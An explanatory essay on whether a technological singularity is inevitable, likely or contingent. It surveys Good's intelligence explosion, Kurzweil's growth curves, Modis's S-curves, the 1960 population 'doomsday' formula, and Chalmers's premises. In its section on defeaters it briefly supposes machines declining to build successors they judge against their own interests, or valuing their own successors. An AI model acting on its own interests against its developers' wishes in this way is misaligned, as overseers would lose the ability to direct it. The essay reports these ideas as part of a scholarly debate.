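# Is the Technological Singularity Inevitable, Likely or Contingent? The Arguments and the Confidence of Experts

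## What the singularity claim says, and what "inevitable" would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In most versions, artificial intelligence becomes good enough at research to design better machines, which then design still better ones, and humans no longer determine the pace of progress. Writers have argued about the idea since the 1950s, and much of the debate is about how sure anyone can be that it will happen. Some call it inevitable, while others think it is unlikely or depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

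### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject second-hand. In a memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and a founder of game theory and computing. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gives the idea only one sentence and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He mentions no thinking machines and gives no date, and "gives the appearance" is much weaker than a forecast.

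The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so if such a machine were built, it could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good was much less sure that anyone would build the first one soon, which he thought "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

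Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He suspected that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress.

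### Three claims under one name

Later writers gave the word more meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Most of the nine fall into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He complained that people kept mashing the three together into "Singularity paste".

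One claim is accelerating change. Existing technology helps people develop new technology, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and came faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong form of this claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when inventions will arrive. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known version. A second claim is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one sooner than the last did. In Yudkowsky's strong form, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The third claim, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that there is a horizon beyond which we can't predict the future. To know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play as well as it does, and by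 the same reasoning nobody can foresee what minds much cleverer than ours would do.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to 2099 assumes that the arrival of machines smarter than people will not speed up the trend, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. They also assume that the machines' arrival will not make what comes afterwards impossible to predict, which contradicts the horizon claim.

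Amnon Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy* that the careful accounts all combine superintelligence (AI, or enhanced humans, far beyond the best human minds), acceleration and a discontinuity in history. Eden traces the name to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside. But Eden also describes the work of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. It is therefore possible to accept some parts of the claim and reject others, and evidence for one part may not be evidence for another. For example, a long, steady record of faster chips supports accelerating change but is weak evidence on whether machines can improve themselves.

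"Singularity" is still used ambiguously. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a claim about accelerating change. It is clearer to reserve "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer foresee or steer what happens, and "intelligence explosion" for one process that might lead there.

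### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People also confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, which gives it a constant doubling time. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account earning 1% a year, which doubles about every 70 years and has no special date on its curve. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years, because 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + ... adds up to 64.

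| Year | Exponential (doubles every 32 years) | Hyperbolic, 64/(64 − year) | Time to the next hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 years |
| 32 | 2 | 2 | 16 years |
| 48 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 years |
| 56 | 3.4 | 8 | 4 years |
| 60 | 3.7 | 16 | 2 years |
| 62 | 3.8 | 32 | 1 year |
| 63 | 3.9 | 64 | 6 months |
| 64 | 4 | no finite value | – |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first 32 years. At year 16 they are at 1.41 and 1.33, close enough that rough data could fit either one.

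Sandberg discusses a formula that covers both. The stock of knowledge, X, grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the doubling times lengthen. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic column in the table shows the case φ = 2.

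The best-known argument for hyperbolic growth in AI goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and is retold in Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then computers of human ability take over. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on, and the infinite series ends four years after it began. Critics dispute both of the argument's assumptions, that thinking speed is all that limits research and that every doubling takes the same amount of thought.

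Few writers on the singularity expect literally infinite growth, so the objection that nothing can grow to infinity, though true, does not refute most versions of the claim. Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change in finite time, but says the laws of physics will probably prevent one. He adds that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that merely reaching those limits would transform the world. Sandberg found few writers, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. He also notes that whether growth looks exponential depends on how intelligence is measured, since an exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

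Felten went further and claimed that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments with the example of human population, whose growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano has the stronger argument about the past, though he too expects growth to hit limits eventually.

The most famous hyperbola to have failed also described population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it implies a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, the biologist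 Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Still, the formula tracked the real totals fairly well until about 1993. Cohen said it left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, about thirty years before the population total visibly departed from the curve. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster expected that some limit would keep the population from becoming infinite. A curve that reaches infinity on a particular date is good evidence that something will change before then, but it doesn't show whether the change will be a transformation or a slowdown.

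### Four questions that run together

There are four separate questions about a singularity: whether it is possible, whether it will ever happen, whether it will happen by some date, and whether it would follow if somebody built human-level AI. Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Vinge's paper answers each question with a different degree of confidence.

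Vinge left open whether the singularity was possible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion, and "we might never see a Singularity". But he argued that if it can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any ban. He would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He also saw "little doubt" that once a machine matched human ability, more intelligent ones would follow shortly.

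A person can mix these answers. Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years but still thought runaway growth in intelligence improbable. Someone else might accept all of Good's argument but doubt that anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine.

Probability theory has a notation for this. Write P(S) for the probability of a singularity this century, P(H) for the probability of human-level AI this century, and P(S|H) for the probability of a singularity given human-level AI. P(S|H) is a conditional probability; P(S) is unconditional. They are related by

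P(S) = P(S|H) × P(H) + P(S|not H) × P(not H).

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a singularity would follow human-level AI but gives human-level AI itself only a 40% chance. Together these imply a 38% chance of a singularity by that route. If the forecaster also allows a 5% chance that a singularity would happen without human-level AI, such as by Vinge's biological route, that adds 3% (5% of the remaining 60%), for a total of 41%. The forecaster is then 95% sure of the conditional claim but still thinks a singularity will probably not happen. Much of the apparent certainty in this literature, including Good's, is about the conditional claim.

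The probability of a singularity by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability of one by 2050, and the probability that one ever happens cannot be lower than either. If a predicted date passes without a singularity, that counts against the forecaster's method but does not refute the claim that one will happen eventually. Because that claim has no deadline, there is no date on which anyone could show it to be false.

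### Inevitable, likely, contingent

An event is inevitable, as the term is used here, if it is bound to happen whatever people choose, provided technological civilisation survives. The condition excludes cases such as a war that destroys that civilisation, after which nobody claims a singularity would still arrive. A worldwide ban that held permanently would refute inevitability. An event is likely if the evidence makes it more probable than not, but something could still prevent it. An event is contingent if it depends on events or choices that could have gone, or could still go, another way.

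A contingent outcome, one that depends on human choices, can still be almost certain. Suppose twenty countries could each build some technology, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of deciding to. The chance that none of them builds it is 0.8^20, or about 1%, so at least one almost certainly will. But this near-certainty depends on the countries deciding separately. If a treaty tied their decisions together, so that either all of them built it or none did, still with a one-in-five chance, the probability would fall from 99% to 20%.

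The line between inevitable and very probable is not always sharp. Hutter, who suspected that a singularity might already be unavoidable, compared society to a spaceship near a black hole that might in principle escape but in practice has too little thrust. If no engine burn could save the ship, its fall is inevitable in the sense above. If the engines are strong enough but the crew will probably not fire them in time, the fall is only very probable, and it still makes sense to urge the crew to act.

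To call a singularity inevitable is to make a claim about the world, while a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim, so a person could reasonably be 60% confident that a singularity is inevitable.

### Giving a probability to something that happens once

The probability of a single event such as the singularity is usually read as a degree of belief, because we can't rerun the twenty-first century many times and count how often the event happens. A bet can make that belief concrete. A person who gives an event a 70% probability should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

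A single event cannot show whether such a probability was sound, because an event given 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. It takes a long record to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict, such as 70% of the time for those given 70% and 90% of the time for those given 90%. If only half of someone's 90% forecasts come true, that person is overconfident, and a listener should discount the next one. Ulam reports, for example, that most of von Neumann's political and military forecasts around the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and it did not come. It would take several such misses in a row to show that he was overconfident.

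No evidence can change a belief held with 100% certainty. Someone who is 99% sure holds odds of 99 to 1, and evidence that is ten times more likely if the belief is false than if it is true cuts those odds to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as beliefs to be revised on evidence, so "unquestionably" was a careless word by his own standard. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could in principle change his mind.

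Writers on the singularity take four main positions. Some hold that it is inevitable, because evolution and technology obey laws of acceleration that no human decision alters. Some hold that it is likely, and will follow from human-level AI unless something stops it. Others think it improbable, either because evolution gives little reason to expect it or because self-improvement will slow down before it accelerates out of control. The rest regard it as contingent on what people choose to build, fund and forbid. A singularity cannot be both inevitable and contingent, but a contingent one could be likely or improbable.

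## The case that it is inevitable: growth curves and laws of evolution

Some writers think a singularity is inevitable because progress has been speeding up for all of recorded history, perhaps since the origin of life, and because they believe this acceleration follows a law. They accept that wars, bans and elections can decide who builds a particular machine, or delay it by some years, but they don't think these can stop the trend. The best known, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues mainly from the falling price of computing. Others argue from lists of great turning points since the beginning of the universe, or compare technological progress to the growth of an embryo.

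### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each stage of evolution produces the tools that build the next. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked. Much later, evolution produced a species that could reason and had thumbs, which let it make tools and then use them to make better ones. Because each stage starts with better methods than the last, Kurzweil argues, progress gets exponentially faster. The rate of exponential growth also rises, he says, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

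Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns allows for the fact that no single technology can improve forever. He calls a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers faster, a "paradigm". Each paradigm grows exponentially until it has used up its potential, and then a new one replaces it.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The chips that Moore's law describes were the fifth paradigm on the chart, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, which is a good reason to think it did not depend on any one decision.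 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth paradigm to follow.

He also calculated that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from the single assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The century's ten decades would then run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the 2000 rate, which adds up to 10 × 2,046, or 20,460, years of progress. But progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether its rate doubled in any given decade.

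The date of 2045 also comes from the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, about as many as he thought all human brains together could perform. A trillion dollars, a plausible year's spending on computing, would then buy a billion times as many. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with 2029 for human-level AI. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil presents the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not merely likely.

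Even if the projection is right, the law gives a date of 2045 only if the threshold is set at a billion. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, but where such a curve seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by about ten years.

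It is also doubtful that a new paradigm will always arrive when one is needed. Five successive paradigms are decent evidence about computing, but other technologies have had similar runs that ended. Trains, propeller aircraft and jets each raised the top speed of passenger travel, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. Airliners have been slower since Concorde retired in 2003. Supersonic travel was still physically possible, but it was expensive and noisy, and too few people would pay for it.

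### Turning points since the origin of life

Kurzweil's 2005 book also charts milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the present, with ever shorter gaps between them. The economic historian Graeme Snooks and the physicist Alexander Panov each described a similar pattern, arguing that the intervals between the great turning points have been shortening in a regular way. Writers on Big History, a field that treats the universe, life and humanity as one continuous story, call this pattern the Snooks-Panov curve.

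The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to two such lists. One was a list of 27 milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used. The other was Panov's list of 20. For each turning point, Korotayev divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate of turning points per year. The rates on Modis's list closely follow the formula

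rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

This formula gives about one turning point per century around 1829, one per thousand years around the year 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago. The wait for the next turning point is always about half the time left until 2029, which makes the curve hyperbolic. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling it exponential. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, but with an end date of 2027. Each formula accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in its list.

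Korotayev was struck by the match because the lists were independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's project, and they shared no sources. The lists agreed closely on both the name and the date of only one event, the origin of life.

The curves may match because people remember recent history in more detail. Someone in 2000 might list events from 8 billion, 4 billion and 2 billion years ago, and so on down to 8, 4 and 2 years ago. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age. This is nearly Korotayev's formula, but with an end date of 2000. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity due in about 1500. Using different sources would not remove a bias that both compilers shared. If two lists that disagree about most of the events still produce the same curve, the curve may depend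 little on the events.

Some of the acceleration is real despite this objection. Billions of years passed between the first cells and the first animals, but only about 11,000 between the first farms and the first computers. The objection does mean, however, that the closeness of the fit is poor evidence for the date.

Some of the people who take the curve most seriously think the acceleration will soon end. Korotayev does not expect a singularity. He reads the end date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow, and he repeated that conclusion in later work (Korotayev, 2022). Another Big History article, *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, also argues that the trend will not continue.

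### Acceleration as development

The American futurist John Smart offers a reason why the trend would be inevitable, which a growth curve alone does not provide. In the essay *Evo Devo Universe?* (2008), he distinguishes evolution, which tries things out with unpredictable results, from development, which reaches much the same result every time. Identical twins show both. Chance events in the womb give them different fingerprints, but both twins grow two eyes and a heart and reach puberty at about the same age. Smart thinks the universe develops as well as evolves, and that the move towards faster, denser and more efficient computing is part of its development. On this view, a different history would have had different species and inventors but would still have accelerated.

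Biologists can tell development from accident because they have watched huge numbers of embryos reach the same form. We have only one history of technology, so we can't make the same comparison. Smart's best evidence is that evolution has produced some features, such as eyes, many times, though biologists disagree about whether technological intelligence is such a feature.

The comparison with an embryo also counts against runaway growth. An embryo grows extremely fast at first, then more slowly, and the adult stops growing. If technology develops as an organism does, we should expect its growth to slow and eventually stop too.

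### Modis and the S-curve

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, thinks that maturity is what comes next. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that no natural growth is exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, whose simplest form is the logistic equation:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half of M, and α sets the steepness. Growth at any moment is proportional both to how much has already happened and to how much is still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly while there are few of them and stop when the grass can feed no more. The early part of the curve is almost exactly exponential, so people mistake the whole curve for an exponential. Total US oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell further and further below it.

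Modis worked out when an S-curve begins to look different from an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher than the S-curve, but at half the ceiling it is twice as high. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore probably not passed 13% of its ceiling, and has at least a sevenfold increase to come.

That is a minimum, but Modis needs a maximum to rule out a singularity. He argues that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling is vulnerable to rabbits while it is small. In his three examples, serious effects began at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. If computing is already changing society, it should therefore have reached at least 7% of its ceiling, and can grow by a factor of 14 at most. But three examples and an analogy are weak support for a general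 law. Computers could transform the world at a thousandth of their potential, and if Hutter is right about how far they are from the physical limits, they have already done so at much less than that.

In reply to the S-curve argument, Kurzweil accepts that growth must level off eventually, but thinks this will happen so long after the singularity that it makes no difference. He also says that when one technology's S-curve flattens, another begins, as with the five paradigms of computing. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves adds up to a large one with its own ceiling. In his model, the small curves are longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. Someone who sees a computer maker's product names changing three times as often as before could therefore conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same shortening as a sign of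 acceleration, so shorter cycles alone cannot show which of them is right.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to find in advance. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and found growth already flattening. Another, fitted to the population since the time of Christ, had a ceiling of 1,750 billion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. Growth has already passed some of his other ceilings. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold after 2012. The largest graphics processors had about 7 billion transistors that year, and Nvidia's Blackwell, which joins two pieces of silicon, had 208 billion in 2024. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two thirds of all people were online.

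In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also checks the milestones against later events. He reports that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none arrived. His S-curve puts the next one in about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. The test is fair in principle, but it depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone on the scale of agriculture or the steam engine. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, rose in the decade after 2008, and a historian in 2050 might well count it as one.

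Like Kurzweil, Modis does not leave the outcome to human decisions. He believes that society restrains runaway trends without anyone intending it. US road deaths, for instance, stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades while the number of cars soared. He thinks campaigners such as Ralph Nader, who fought for safer cars in the 1960s, unknowingly helped keep that rate steady. Modis thus replaces Kurzweil's law of acceleration with a law of restraint, but he too relies on curves interpreted after the fact.

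### A formula that fitted for two thousand years

World population is a better test of such laws than a list of milestones, because the data are estimates of a single quantity and nobody had to decide which events were important. The 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, which gave the date of 13 November 2026, also had a proposed cause behind its curve. In most species, crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. As Hart (2026), in *News just in*, puts it, people have an advantage over bacteria, which is that we can think. The growth rate should then rise with the number of people, N:

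dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

which reaches infinity at the date t₀. The best fit to their 24 population estimates had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. With k so close to 1, growth is proportional to about the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic case φ = 2.

At the start of 1960, 66.87 years are left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula implies at that moment, which is 0.99 divided by the years left.

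| Start of year | Years left | Formula | Actual population (approx.) | Growth rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

The formula slightly underestimated the population in 1960 and continued to underestimate it until the early 1990s. Critics had expected it to fail much sooner. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who predicted that the formula would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable.

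The formula failed because births fell. Population growth slowed from a little over 2% a year at its peak to about 1% by 2020, when the formula predicted 14%. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that roughly such a fall would be needed to hold the population steady, and they discussed achieving it through heavy taxes on large families. Few countries apart from China needed anything so drastic. Modis thinks the main cause was rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. Prosperity had earlier sped up growth by keeping more children alive, but it later led parents to want fewer, which the formula did not account for.

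Two thousand years of close agreement, with a typical error of 7%, therefore did not guarantee that the cause behind the curve would last. The population had doubled only about five times in that period, and the formula required it to double infinitely many times in the 66 years that remained. Von Foerster and his colleagues considered the extrapolation safe partly because, in years, it went only 4% beyond the period their data covered. Measured in doublings, almost everything predicted by any hyperbolic forecast of a singularity lies outside the data.

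The failure is much weaker evidence about whether AI progress will slow down. Parents chose to have smaller families, but a company has no similar reason to run fewer copies of an AI program. AI might even restart the old feedback if a richer economy could buy more computer chips to act as researchers, and their discoveries made it richer still. That depends on how well AI can do research and how fast new ideas become harder to find, neither of which can be estimated from population figures.

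### Signs in the economy

If a singularity were close, economic statistics might show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that computing and AI were about to make economic growth rise sharply. In his model, growth speeds up if information can easily replace the other things the economy uses, because spending then moves to the part of the economy that is improving fastest. Otherwise, the parts that improve slowly hold overall growth back. For example, even if computing became almost free, a haircut would still take a barber half an hour, and services like haircuts would make up a growing share of spending.

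Nordhaus used the model to identify several signs of an approaching singularity. Productivity growth should be accelerating, the prices of capital goods such as machines should be falling ever faster, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should be rising towards 100%. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that only two of his seven signs were present, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six tests from the version that Nordhaus published in 2021, and concludes from them that no singularity will come before 2100.

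That is a long projection from data that end before ChatGPT. A hyperbolic curve looks ordinary for most of its length, so unremarkable statistics from the 2010s could not rule out a sharp rise a few decades later, or a singularity at some point.

The tests count more against Kurzweil's argument than against I. J. Good's. If the law of accelerating returns has held throughout history, the enormous fall in the price of computing since the 1970s should have made productivity grow faster, and it didn't. Kurzweil answers that official statistics miss much of the value of cheap and free digital products. That may account for some of the gap, but it also rules out one of the few ways to test the law outside computing. Good's intelligence explosion would begin only once machines could do the research themselves, so slow growth before then is weak evidence against it.

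## The case that it is likely unless something stops it

Good's intelligence explosion requires a series of events in which each makes the next probable, not a law of history. A war, a ban or a technical limit could interrupt the series at any step. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful account of these steps. In September 2026 a group of 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an updated version.

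### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
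2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. If all three premises are true and there are no defeaters, superintelligence follows within a few centuries. Most advocates of the singularity thought in decades, but Chalmers chose looser time limits to make his premises easier to defend.

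Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The simulation would not have to be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to, but he later gave that argument a secondary role because our own evolution may have been luck.

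Chalmers admitted that the history of AI was full of optimistic predictions that failed. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 all come from machine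 learning, and their developers have made them more capable in both ways. The second premise therefore looks more likely to be true now than it did in 2010.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks it depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Forty-nine generations would give more than a hundredfold increase in intelligence.

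If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% beyond the human starting point. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so we could not tell which one we were in from seeing machines improve themselves once.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that small differences in ability can have large results. It doesn't show that those results include a designer more able than Turing, because the computer was not one.

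In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers recounts a parody of the argument by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. The teacher imagined a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do. That includes training teachers, so a superteacher could train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers suggests that AI design may differ from teaching, since a human brain limits what any pupil can learn.

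By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries fully endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. He was disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine the prospects for a full singularity. David Thorstad did address the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), calling them scientifically implausible.

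Chalmers argues that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, machines could still become faster and more numerous. A system that did in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists on the Manhattan Project did in years would be close to superintelligent, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond them. Most recent arguments also rely on the number and speed of machines.

### What counts as a defeater

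Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters come from what people or machines want. People might lose interest in building AI+, or governments might use laws, money or force to prevent it. The machines might also decline to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would not be in their interests.

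Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but that it is far from obvious there will be any. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He also grants that a singularity may well become inevitable if the first AI+ places great value on creating something more intelligent than itself.

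Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops someone from using an ability they already have. If anything that could prevent a singularity counted, the conclusion would be trivially true. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the ability was never there, which would make the third premise false. He concedes that the line is blurry and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it.

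If a shortage of computer chips stalled self-improvement, a defender of Chalmers's argument could call the shortage a situational defeater and say the argument was still sound, even though there would be no singularity. Chalmers gives a probability for human-level AI but none for superintelligence. His argument that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters" can't show that it is likely without an estimate of how probable the defeaters are.

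### Loosemore and Goertzel on bottlenecks

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel assume that somebody has already built a machine able to understand its own design and good enough to get a job in an AI laboratory. They then ask what could prevent an explosion, which they define as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human level. At 1,000 times, a thousand years of science might arrive in one year.

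"Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable," by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, examines a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by Anders Sandberg. It argues that lack of investment will not be one, because governments and companies would compete to fund a machine that could improve itself. If the machine's software proves too complex to improve, it can design faster hardware for itself. A machine that needed a supercomputer would be hard to copy, which would slow the start of the explosion but not stop it, since hardware gets cheaper. Limits on signal speed should not matter for a long time either, because neurons send signals only about once a millisecond and electronic parts could run the same design a thousand times faster.

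Slow experiments are the most serious item on the list, because even clever researchers have to wait for results. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that research laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not that experiments take too long. It would be a strange coincidence if we had reached the limits on the supply of scientists and the speed of experiments at the same time.

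That is a fair reason to think experiments could go faster, but it doesn't show that they could go a thousand times faster. Suppose a research project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments. If machines do the thinking 1,000 times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the whole project goes just under ten times faster. To approach a thousandfold speedup, the machines would have to cut the waiting time almost as much as the thinking time. They might do some of this by designing better experiments, but nobody knows how much.

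Loosemore and Goertzel also make their conclusion easier to reach by not requiring speed. They would count a rise in intelligence that took a century as "an explosion of sorts", which is much less than most people mean by a singularity. Their confidence also varies within the article. They warn early on that too many factors interact for any reliable conclusion, but by the end they say the step from their machine to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".
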